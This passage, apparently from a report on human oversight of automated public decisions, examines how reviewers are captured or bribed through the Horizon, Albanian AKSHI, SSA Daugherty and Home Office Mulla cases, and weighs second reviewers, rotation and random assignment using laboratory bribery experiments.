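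The British Post Office is a documented case of such dependence. The government-owned company used an accounting system called Horizon from the Japanese firm Fujitsu. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 of the people who ran its branches, relying on cash shortfalls that appeared in Horizon. The parallel with a scoring model isn't exact, because Horizon kept accounts and made no recommendations. But the Post Office's investigators and lawyers, like reviewers, had to judge whether a figure on a screen reflected a real theft.

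The Post Office relied on Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon accounting system, to judge whether the system was reliable. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records, and one of its engineers gave evidence in several prosecutions that Horizon was reliable. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told a public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose evidence properly.

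Fujitsu's influence explains only part of what happened, because the Post Office had its own reasons to believe in Horizon. But the people who most needed an independent opinion of the software were relying on Fujitsu, which made it. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, six years after the High Court's ruling, which suggests how hard switching can be.

Reviewers may also hope to work for the supplier later. The best evidence on this "revolving door" comes from settings without automated decisions. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a 2018 working paper, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who approve or reject applications one at a time, much as a benefits reviewer does. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards firms that might have hired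 them but did not, and the effect was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

The revolving door can also have the opposite effect. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. Outcomes were generally tougher when the commission's lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients in such cases. A lawyer who wants that kind of job has a reason to show skill in court.

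The difference may lie in what each future employer can see and value. A law firm wants to hire formidable opponents, and it can identify them at trial. A firm that applies for patents benefits directly from lenient examiners. A software supplier seems closer to the patent applicant, because a reviewer who documents its model's failures in detail costs it money, although a good supplier might well hire that reviewer to fix them. This comparison between patents and software is an inference.

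### The builders of Albania's "AI minister"

Outside parties can also target the people who build and run a government's systems. Prosecutors in Albania allege that two businessmen gained control over purchasing at AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society. AKSHI comes under the prime minister's office and runs the country's online public services. It also built Diella, a chatbot that Prime Minister Edi Rama made a cabinet minister in 2025, promising that it would help clean up public procurement.

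Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, were put under house arrest in December 2025 in an investigation by SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime. SPAK suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated tenders, and named the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj as the group's leaders.

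By August 2026 the investigation covered 19 purchases with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated the prices, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by a network of journalists, adds allegations of kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

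If the kickbacks and threats took place, they were bribery and coercion, which go further than capture. But prosecutors also describe a standing arrangement at the top of an agency, under which the agency repeatedly served outside businesses in its purchasing.

None of this has been proved. In August, IntelliNews reported that nobody had yet been indicted. An appeal court overturned part of the asset seizures, which had exceeded €40 million. French police arrested Beqiraj in July, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Appeals House Arrest Order* (2026) reported that Agasi was still in pretrial detention at the end of September. The High Court has since eased the restrictions on Karçanaj. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* of 6 October, she must now report to the judicial police twice a month and may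 not leave the country.

The investigation was still growing in November. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators suspect that companies linked to Agasi sent money to a business connected with a brother of Vlora Hyseni, the former head of the state intelligence service, possibly in return for information and support.

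Diella's part in this is small. The purchase of its development was not among the suspect tenders. In practice it helped people apply for public services online, and Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* article from early 2026, described the assessment of bids as still to come. Koha also mentions experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited the AI ministry with more impartial tender decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a system that had not begun to assess bids. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

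The government then announced a larger role for Diella. On 17 November 2026 Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (Abc News, 2026) reports Rama's promise that everything would pass through Diella. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join soon (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026). "Passing through" a system could mean anything from filing documents to choosing the winner, and which it means matters far more than the ministerial title.

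The case matters for human review because whoever builds a system has more power over its results than anyone who checks them afterwards, though it does not show a corrupted AI or a captured reviewer. A corrupt builder can change the rule for every case at once, while a corrupt reviewer can sell favours only in the cases that reach them, and each favour may leave an override in the log.

Suppose a system scores bids on price and experience, each out of 100. A newcomer gets 90 for price and 40 for experience, and an established contractor gets 70 and 90. If price counts for 80% of the total, the newcomer wins by 80 points to 74. If it counts for 70%, the contractor wins by 76 to 75. Someone can therefore change the winner by moving ten percentage points of weight from price to experience, and the new weights will still look reasonable. A reviewer who checks the bid against them will find that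 the sums are right and approve it, and so would a second reviewer.

Losing bidders have the strongest motive to question the weights, so the alleged threats against complainants are the most worrying part of the Albanian case for anyone designing such a system. Some of AKSHI's purchases were also state secrets, so fewer outsiders could have objected. The government promises that Diella's decisions will be open to audit. For that to help, auditors would need the history of the weights as well as the individual scores, and would have to get that history from a source other than the people who set the weights.

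## How individual reviewers are compromised

Few people can change the weights in a scoring system, but any reviewer who can approve a case alone can sell approvals. Two proven cases, one American and one British, show how such sales work. People made all the decisions in both, so neither case is evidence about algorithms. But both officials were in a reviewer's position, because they worked from a computerised queue and could turn a refusal into an approval.

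### A judge who chose his own cases

David Daugherty was an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits in the United States. These judges decide appeals from claimants, most of whom have already been refused twice. Eric Conn, a lawyer in a Kentucky town of about 500 people, represented thousands of such claimants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Administrative Law Judge Pleads Guilty* reports that Daugherty admitted taking more than $609,000 in cash from Conn between November 2004 and April 2011.

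SSA had a rule to stop lawyers from picking their judge. The chief judge of each office was supposed to assign cases in rotation, oldest first, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Hearing Office Case Rotation Among Administrative Law Judges* (2013). At Daugherty's office in Huntington, West Virginia, a docket clerk assigned the cases. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Social Security Disability Benefits* (2014), a published hearing, and *Affidavit of Special Agent in Charge Michael McGill* describe how the scheme got around the rule.

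1. Routing. Conn had his clients ask for hearings at a small satellite office near his firm. Huntington's judges staffed it, so the cases went to Huntington wherever the clients lived.
2. Selection. Daugherty went into the case system and assigned Conn's cases to himself before the clerk had entered them. If another judge already had a case, he moved it to his own list. The system did not show who had made the change.
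3. The order. Each month he phoned Conn's firm with the names of 30 to 50 people he intended to approve. For each one he said whether he wanted "mental" or "physical" evidence.
4. The evidence. The firm kept about 20 versions of a medical form, already filled in, that described what a claimant could still do at work. An employee picked one at random, and a doctor on Conn's payroll signed it.
5. The decision. Daugherty approved the claim, usually without a hearing, and cited the doctor's report.
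6. The payment. Once the month's decisions were out, the two men met midway between their offices and Conn handed over the cash.

The scheme was hard to detect from any single file because Daugherty used the monthly phone call to order the evidence that would justify his decisions. A colleague who later opened a file would have found a thinly reasoned decision supported by a medical opinion. Somebody could detect the fraud only by comparing the forms. One version attributed exactly the same limitations to 97 different people.

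### Why his managers tolerated it

In 2010 Daugherty decided 1,375 cases, about twice the upper end of the 500 to 700 decisions a year that SSA wanted from each judge. He approved all but four. The average approval rate that year was 67%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012).

Congress had been pressing SSA to clear its backlog, and the average wait for a hearing fell from 514 days to 353 by 2012. The Huntington office became the second most productive in the country. Its managers got pay rises, some got bonuses, and SSA promoted the office's chief judge, Charlie Andrus. Sarah Carver, a case technician at Huntington, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that managers held back finished approvals for Conn's clients so that they would count towards the next month's target. Anyone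 who had stopped Daugherty would have had to explain a sudden drop in the office's output.

Andrus may have had a motive besides meeting targets. According to McGill, Conn told investigators that he had paid Andrus too, but McGill lists convictions only for Conn, Daugherty and a psychologist. Targets are enough to explain why the other managers ignored the problem.

Staff reported the problem. Jennifer Griffith, the docket clerk, kept getting reprimands for cases that had disappeared from her list. She ran daily reports, worked out that Daugherty was taking the cases, and gave her managers the name and Social Security number for each one. She testified that her supervisor then timed her visits to the bathroom and told her that she would be gone by the end of the year. She left in 2007 on her doctor's advice. When she later settled a claim over her forced resignation, SSA had her agree not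 to apply for a job there for five years.

Carver, who was also a union official, warned in a 2007 email that the Conn situation was "going to bite this office in the butt one day". She stayed in her job, and her managers suspended her. After a newspaper exposed the scheme in 2011, Andrus and Conn had a former police officer follow her on days she worked from home, hoping to film her out shopping. He found nothing, so he filmed her on a weekend, and somebody altered the video to make it look as if it was shot during working hours.

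Griffith had also called the inspector general's fraud hotline in 2009, but nobody called back until April 2011. The office's own accounts differ on when its investigation began. McGill dates it to a referral in February 2011, while the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme* (2020) says it followed the *Wall Street Journal*'s article that May. Both dates are at least three years after Griffith and Carver put their complaints in writing.

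### What a decision cost

The published figures for the bribes do not appear to match. Daugherty's plea covers about 3,149 cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Social Security Administrative Law Judge Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, so the $609,000 in bribes works out at about $193 per case. But Easterbrook (2020), in *Tyler Jaxson v. Andrew Saul*, an appeal court's opinion about one of the claimants, puts the price at $400 per favourable decision, as does McGill. At that price, 3,149 approvals would have cost $1.26 million, and $609,000 would have bought only about 1,520.

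Part of the gap probably comes from how the deal began. According to Conn's plea agreement, as reported by The Washington Times (2017), Daugherty first asked for $5,000 to help a relative in rehab, and payment per approval came later. The total is also a minimum, pieced together from cash Daugherty had spread across several bank accounts. Conn admitted to a larger sum, about $10,000 a month from December 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Social Security Disability Lawyer Pleads Guilty*. That comes to roughly $770,000, still far short of the $1.26 million he would have paid at $400 for each of the 3,149 cases. So unless both men heavily understated the payments, Conn cannot have paid $400 every time. Most likely, $400 was the agreed price once the arrangement had settled down, and $193 is an average that includes cases he got for less or for nothing.

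The $550 million in the prosecutors' headlines is an estimate of lifetime benefits, most of which SSA had not yet paid. The sentencing announcement ties it to the cases for which Conn paid Daugherty. The Senate investigators had earlier reached almost the same figure, $546 million, for only the 1,823 people on the monthly lists they obtained, which ran from June 2006 to July 2010. The prosecutors probably relied on that estimate, in which case their figure leaves out several years of the scheme. Either way, it doesn't cover everything Daugherty approved, which the Senate investigators put at $2.5 billion over six years. It also doesn't measure the loss, since some of these claimants really were disabled.

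The Senate figures imply about $300,000 in lifetime benefits per person, or 750 times the $400 bribe. Daugherty sold his decisions so cheaply partly because he sold them to Conn, who received only a fee out of each award, rather than to the claimants. Easterbrook puts the fee at $5,000 or more, though the Senate's totals suggest an average nearer $2,500. The bribe was therefore between 8% and 16% of Conn's fee.

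Daugherty's bribes were only $400 each, but he took enough of them to collect about $94,000 a year on top of his salary. Judges like him earned an average of $137,000 in 2004 and $155,000 in 2011. An agency that judges temptation by the size of a single bribe would have seen little to worry about. As in the formula for a self-interested reviewer, the number of cases he could sell mattered just as much, and he had found a way to increase that number himself.

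### What happened to the claimants

Daugherty got four years in prison and an order to repay over $93 million. Conn fled to Honduras before his sentencing and eventually received 27 years in prison. Conn's clients, many of whom knew nothing about the bribes, had to prove their disabilities again.

In 2015 the inspector general gave SSA the names of 1,787 people whose claims might involve fraud. By law, SSA then had to decide each claim again, disregarding any evidence it had reason to believe was fraudulent. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Griffith v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), SSA began doing so nearly ten years after it learned of the scheme.

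Tyler Jaxson was one of the 1,787. He had applied in 2009 and missed all three examinations that SSA arranged. Daugherty approved his claim in June 2010 without a hearing, relying on one of Conn's doctors. In April 2016 Jaxson had to show another judge that he had been disabled six years earlier, without using that doctor's report, and he lost. The appeals court ruled in 2020 that SSA should have let him argue that the report was honest, though the court doubted he would succeed.

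In the first round of hearings, about 800 people lost their benefits and 700 kept them, according to Law360's *In Appalachia, A Lawyer's Vast Fraud Dogs Destitute Clients*. Nearly half of those approved by a corrupt judge could still prove their cases after SSA had thrown out their doctors' reports. Some of those who failed may also have been disabled, because medical evidence from years before is hard to replace.

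Relief for Conn's former clients came slowly. Court orders restored benefits to about 230 people, according to ABC News' *Ex-clients of Social Security fraudster Eric Conn won't owe back payments*. Louisville Public Media's *Lawyer Eric Conn's scammed clients get new shot at disability benefits* (2023) reported that a January 2023 settlement let about 500 others ask for a new hearing. SSA had also been demanding that people repay the benefits they had received. In August 2024, 13 years after Daugherty retired, SSA's commissioner told a senator in a letter that the agency would stop collecting these debts and refund what it had already taken (Social Security Administration, 2024).

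### An asylum official who rang applicants

Imran Mulla's scheme was much smaller and lasted only weeks. He was an executive officer in a British Home Office asylum team in Manchester, where he interviewed applicants and managed a digital caseload. He had taken the department's courses on data protection and on fraud, bribery and corruption. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Home Office employee jailed for bribery* describes what he did.

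On 15 February 2024 the Home Office refused asylum to Nural Amin Begh, a man from Bangladesh. Mulla found his details in the department's systems and contacted him the next day. Six days later Begh sent £1,500 to Mulla's bank account. On 13 March Mulla allocated the case to himself, against policy, and granted asylum. Begh made further payments totalling £3,500 over the next few months.

Mulla had meanwhile approached a second applicant, a Turkish man still waiting for a decision. Using a false name, he told the man that a refusal was likely but £2,000 would help. This was closer to extortion than to a favour, since the man may have been entitled to asylum anyway. The man told his solicitor, and police arrested Mulla on 19 March. A judge jailed Mulla for four and a half years in 2025 and Begh for 18 months.

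Mulla's account evidently let him do three things that his job did not require. He could look up people outside his own caseload, including their contact details and whether they had just lost their cases. He could allocate a case to himself. He could also replace a colleague's refusal with a grant, apparently without anyone else agreeing. The software allowed all this even though policy forbade at least allocating cases to himself, and his guilty plea to unauthorised access to computer material shows that he had no right to make some of the searches.

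### What makes a reviewer worth bribing

Although Daugherty was a senior judge with one regular customer and Mulla was a junior official who phoned strangers, their positions had four things in common.

Both could search the queue. A corrupt official needs to find people who would pay, and a list of pending or refused cases identifies them. An automated system could make the search easier. In Ruth Dallow's housing office, reviewers can see on screen which applicants the software has marked for refusal before the applicants know. Neither corruption case involved such a system, so this is a guess about how a reviewer like Mulla would use one. Blocking searches, however, would make it harder for staff to look up cases when claimants ring or colleagues are ill.

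Daugherty and Mulla could also choose their cases. Otherwise, Daugherty could have sold Conn only the cases he received by rotation, and Mulla could not have promised Begh anything. Both agencies had a rule against choosing cases, but relied on reviewers to obey it. After the scandal, SSA changed its system so that judges can no longer assign cases to themselves. It could have made this change years earlier, when Griffith first explained where her cases were going.

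Conn needed to pay only one judge per case, since one judge's signature was enough to approve a claim. The Social Security Administration's hearings added to the risk, because the claimant had a lawyer and the government usually had nobody there to argue against the claim.

Finally, nobody routinely checked the decisions afterwards. Appeals are the usual check on a reviewer, but people appeal against refusals, and both men were selling approvals. SSA did not begin reviewing samples of unappealed approvals until the 2011 fiscal year, about six years into the scheme. Begh's grant might have stood indefinitely if Mulla had not also phoned another man, who talked to his solicitor.

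Computer records can make misconduct both easier to commit and easier to detect. Griffith thought that Daugherty began taking cases from her list when the office moved to electronic files in 2005, which let him reach a case before she saw it. Carver said that the same files made the number of Conn approvals obvious to anyone who looked. For years, the information needed to catch Daugherty was available to people who had no power to act on it.

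### How often officials are caught

Few such cases reach court. In *Immigration Officers*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the British minister Eagle (2025) reported that four immigration officials had been successfully prosecuted since January 2020 after Home Office investigations, three for immigration offences and one, presumably Mulla, for both immigration offences and bribery. In the preceding ten years there were 27 prosecutions for immigration offences and one for bribery, which makes two bribery prosecutions in about 15 years.

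The true number of corrupt officials is almost certainly higher, mainly because a successful bribe has no obvious victim to complain. Begh got asylum and Conn got his fees, so neither had a reason to complain. Mulla was exposed because he approached someone who didn't want to pay. A more careful official would have avoided that, so the cases that reach court probably over-represent careless officials.

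Conviction counts also omit people whom prosecutors know about but don't charge. The US Justice Department sought no indictments against two doctors who, according to McGill, had signed Conn's false forms. A search for bribery convictions would also miss Daugherty, who pleaded guilty to receiving "illegal gratuities". Counting dismissals would be no more reliable, because the Home Office dismissed only two of the four immigration officials, while one resigned and one reached the end of a contract. A reviewer who takes a job offer or a favour for a relative may never appear in any of these figures.

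None of this shows how large the undercount is. Eagle also gave no figure for how many officials were in a position to take bribes, so no one can calculate a rate from the answer. The fall from about three prosecutions a year to fewer than one might mean that officials have become more honest, or that the Home Office is catching fewer of the dishonest ones.

### Coercion and misuse of accounts

The same four conditions that make it profitable to bribe a reviewer also make it profitable to threaten one. The threat might concern the reviewer's family, a debt or a secret. It might also be a threat to expose a past bribe, so a reviewer who sells one approval may be unable to stop. Good pay and heavy penalties make bribes less attractive but do little against threats, and a heavy penalty gives a blackmailer more power over a reviewer who has already taken money. A way to report threats early without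 losing one's job does help, but Griffith and Carver's experience would have given others in Huntington little reason to expect that protection.

A reviewer's account can be misused even if the reviewer is honest. A colleague may use a screen that someone left unlocked, or an outsider may obtain a password. The log then records the wrong person, and someone who controls two accounts can give both approvals where a rule requires two. If the log omits names, suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Huntington's system did not show who had moved a case, so the clerk who later reported Daugherty's reassignments was the first person suspected of making them.

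## Second reviewers, random assignment and rotation

Daugherty and Mulla could each choose a case and approve it without anyone else's agreement. An agency can respond by requiring a second signature, moving reviewers between posts, or assigning cases to them at random. Most of the experimental evidence on these measures comes from bribery games that students played in laboratories, with no automation involved.

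### Why two people should be harder to bribe than one

If each reviewer has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. A briber also has to pay twice, and the second reviewer might report the offer.

The figure of 0.01% assumes that one reviewer's corruption doesn't make the other's more likely. If someone who works beside a corrupt colleague has a 30% chance of being corrupt as well, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.3%, or 30 times higher. It also matters who picks the pair. In an office of 100 independent reviewers, there is a 26% chance that at least two are corrupt, and the rule won't stop them if one can ask the other to countersign.

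### What happened in the laboratory

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring two officials to agree made corruption more common. The experiment had 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer up to 60 cents, which the experimenter tripled before it reached the official. An official who took the money could then do the briber a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour was worth 80 cents to the briber, cost the official 20 cents, and took €1.20 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

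When one official decided, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. When two decided, 47% succeeded if each received the full bribe and 42% if they had to share it, even though either could veto the deal. If the two had decided independently, each at the single official's rate, about 6% would have succeeded.

Schikora's design separates the effect of sharing a bribe from the effect of deciding together. Sharing the bribe lowered the success rate of deals by five percentage points, though the evidence for this is weak, and bribers partly made up for it by offering more. Deciding together raised the success rate by 22 points, far outweighing the effect of sharing.

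The increase came from how the pairs settled disagreements. The two officials first answered separately. If they differed, they saw each other's answer and answered again, and if they still differed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest official could have vetoed every deal on which they first disagreed, but 73% of these deals went through when each official got the full bribe, and 53% when they shared it. More than half of the statements in the messages were about how to keep the briber paying, and only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others.

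The single officials weren't much more honest, however. They turned down bribes about as often as the pairs did, but were more likely to keep the money without doing the favor. That difference still matters to an agency, which loses money only when the official does the favor.

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, reached a similar result in Germany and China. In both countries, groups of three who could talk to each other were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were offering bribes or taking them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

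Two other experiments are more favourable to the rule. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This setup is closer to a company that requires two signatures on every payment than to an agency with two reviewers. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the rule reduced corruption among officials because it left bribers less certain of success. But the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. A broker who files hundreds of claims with the same housing office could learn that amount.

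Communication may explain much of the disagreement. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that the experiments in which groups were more corrupt had let their members talk, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch had not. He therefore compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who could not. Individuals accepted bribes about equally often, 52% of the time with chat and 50% without. But both officials accepted 41% of bribes with chat and only 25% without, which is the rate expected if the two decided independently. Talking helped the officials coordinate but didn't make them greedier. This is a good hypothesis with some support, but the study is a student's seminar paper with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of money, and its statistical test treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

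None of these percentages applies directly to a government office. Students in Munich who took bribes risked neither a career nor prison. More importantly, the second official could veto a deal but could not report it. In a real office, one honest colleague can end a scheme, as an unwilling applicant ended Mulla's. The games therefore probably understate how much a second reviewer helps when the two reviewers have never met. They may be a better guide to colleagues who have worked together for years and would never report each other.

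### Reviewing in sequence or separately

In most offices the second reviewer sees the first one's answer before giving their own. This is quick, but the second reviewer then has the same reasons to agree with the first as the first had to agree with the software. Suppose that a reviewer working alone misses 30% of the system's errors. Two reviewers working separately would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent. If the second instead follows the first in 80% of cases and judges the rest independently, the pair misses 26%, so the agency gains very little by paying for a second reviewer. Even reviewers who work separately will miss more than 9%, because a claim that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

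Schikora's figures allow a rough comparison for bribery. If the officials' separate first answers had been final, 24% of deals would have succeeded with full bribes and 22% with shared ones. That is about the same as with a single official. Keeping the officials apart would have undone the harm from their talking, but would hardly have made two better than one. (The comparison is only rough because their first answers in later rounds followed earlier conversations.)

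The agency must also decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. If both have to approve a claim before it pays, bribery becomes harder, but the agency also refuses more genuine claims. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of genuine claims and their mistakes are independent, the agency would refuse 19% of them, so Ruth Dallow would be worse off than with one reviewer.

A third reviewer can decide the disputed claims. About 18% of genuine claims would need one, and wrong refusals would fall to 2.8%. The chance that enough reviewers are corrupt to get a bought claim approved would rise from 0.01% to 0.03%, which seems acceptable. The third reviewer should see both reviewers' reasons but not their names, or the problem of deference will return.

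### Moving reviewers between posts

Rotation is a way to keep relationships between bribers and officials short, as Tirole suggested.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this with students in Bonn who played a bribery game for 30 rounds. In one group, from an earlier experiment, each briber had played with the same official throughout. In the new sessions, with 54 participants, the computer re-matched the pairs every round. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings, which averaged about €18 in the new sessions.

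Re-matching cut the average bribe by 44%. The share of rounds in which officials chose the option that helped the briber and harmed everyone else fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received a bribe also became less likely to return the favour, so the fall in harmful choices wasn't only due to smaller offers. The published version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.

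Later experiments mostly found that rotation made officials less corrupt, but their results for bribers differed. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to do what they had been bribed to do when rotation paired them with strangers. German bribers seem to have anticipated this and offered less, while Chinese bribers did not significantly change their behaviour. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions.

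There is far less evidence from real offices. Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed the literature on customs and found that nearly all the support for rotation came from economic models and laboratory experiments. Moldova's customs administration did report a success in 2002. After it rotated 80% of the staff at its Cahul office, the office collected more in a week than it had in the previous month. But this is the administration's own account, and it covers only one office.

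Bergin also collected cases where rotation failed. Corrupt networks in Serbian customs in the 1990s adapted to the new border crossings. In Benin, officials paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the cost. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals. Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings, and a manager can use it to send an awkward subordinate somewhere unpleasant. In *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*, Zeng found little evidence that rotating the officials who are meant to fight corruption strengthened enforcement.

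Rotation also reduces expertise, an effect that Abbink's experiment left out. If a new reviewer works at half speed for four months, an agency that rotates everyone every two years loses a twelfth of its capacity, and one that rotates them every six months loses a third.

An agency can avoid some of the drawbacks of rotation by assigning each case at random and leaving staff where they are. In Abbink's experiment, a computer changed the official a briber dealt with at every meeting. No agency could move its staff that often, but random assignment could have the same effect, so the experiment is arguably better evidence for random assignment than for rotation. Each briber met only three officials, though the participants didn't know that, so random assignment may help even in an office as small as Dallow's.

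### Leaving the choice of reviewer to chance

Under random assignment, the system draws a reviewer's name for each case once the application is complete. The American federal judiciary has supported random assignment of cases since 1995, and according to U.S. Courts it deters people from shopping for a sympathetic judge. Random assignment requires more than one reviewer, however, and some court divisions have only one judge. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) studies a Texas federal court that introduced random assignment after its cases had become concentrated before a single judge. Delaware's business court announced automated assignment in August 2025 after complaints of bias (Bloomberg Government, *Delaware Automates Judge Assignments After Musk Criticism*, 2025).

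Random assignment is useless if a reviewer can change the result afterwards. Daugherty got around his agency's rotation rule by assigning cases to himself. Reviewers should not be able to browse the queue, take a case from it or hand one to a friend. They need a way to decline a case, for instance when they know the applicant, but the system should also pick the replacement reviewer at random and log who asked for the change and why.

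Applicants can get around random assignment by refiling their claims. Someone who has bribed one of three reviewers has a one in three chance of being assigned that reviewer. If they can withdraw the claim and file it again, their chance of success within three attempts is 70%. If there are 100 reviewers, it is 3%. An agency with few reviewers should therefore send a refiled claim back to the reviewer who had it first, unless it has reason to suspect that reviewer.

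The best field evidence comes from Madagascar's main port, where software was supposed to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tests whether some inspectors and brokers were paired more often than chance would predict. If a broker's 300 declarations are assigned at random to three inspectors, each should get about 100, so one who gets 150 stands out. According to VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs*, some pairs did occur too often. The declarations that broke the random-assignment rule were at higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The lost revenue came to about 3% of total taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of it.

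The port then handed the assignment to a third party. This disrupted the old scheme, but Chalendard and colleagues found that it also led to a new form of manipulation that revived the corruption. Taking the draw away from the inspectors' own office was a sensible precaution, but it wasn't enough to end the corruption.

A dispute in Poland raises the question of who should control the random draw. The executive there owns the software that assigns judges to cases, and nobody outside may inspect it. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a Warsaw court removed a judge from cases she already had. The court that referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice says this broke national rules, and has asked whether the arrangement is lawful. It also complains that the system overloads some judges and leaves others with too little to do, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the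 EU faces landmark question*. People assigned by a secret program cannot tell whether the choice was random or deliberate. An agency that assigns reviewers could solve this by publishing the program and, after each draw, the random number it used, so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

Random assignment is compatible with specialist teams like Louisville's, because an agency can draw names within a team if it is large enough.

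### Laux's six principles

Johann Laux's proposal for institutionalised distrust combines several of these measures. It borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can reasonably trust an institution because its rules assume that officials may fail or misbehave. Laux distinguishes reviewers who can influence a decision before it is made from those, such as auditors, who can only correct it later. Both may lack competence, and both may have the wrong incentives. Six principles are supposed to deal with this:

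- Justification. The agency must justify the system and its human oversight with evidence, as Green also proposes.
- Periodical mandates. Auditors serve for limited terms, so that they don't depend on pleasing the firm they audit in order to be hired again.
- Collective decisions. Several people decide together, as on a jury, in case one of them is corrupt.
- Limited competence of institutions. No single oversight body has all the power, and bodies of similar skill can check one another.
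- Justiciability and accountability. People can appeal or go to court, and overseers may be liable for negligence or deliberate failure.
- Transparency. The agency discloses whether human involvement is real, how it works and how well the reviewers perform.

Laux acknowledges that limited terms can conflict with competence, since an auditor may have to leave just after learning the job. One compromise is to rotate auditors but require a minimum level of skill. Laux applies the principle only to auditors and similar bodies, but the evidence on rotation shows the same trade-off for reviewers.

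The case for collective decisions needs more qualification than Laux gives it. Laux warns that groups may amplify their members' errors, and that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. But these warnings concern only competence, and Laux treats the benefit for incentives as dependable. Schikora's results with pairs suggest that this benefit is doubtful too. Two reviewers who work together every day have much more opportunity to collude than a twelve-member jury that meets once.

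An agency should tell the public that it assigns reviewers at random and how often they disagree. It should not publish next week's rota, because that would reveal in advance who will be reviewing, as the Mexican secretary did for money.

A more general objection is that distrust can be expensive and unpleasant. Honest reviewers who resent having every decision checked may quit, leaving the agency with fewer people who know the work. Laux's principles don't include a standard for how much checking is enough, so an agency still has to weigh the harm from too much checking against the harm from too little.

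### An AI system as the second reviewer

Agencies will be tempted to save money by using a second AI system instead of a second person. An AI system can't be bribed, doesn't get tired and can read every payslip in a case file. It would not count as one of the two people required by Article 14(5) of the AI Act, but most government decisions fall outside that rule.

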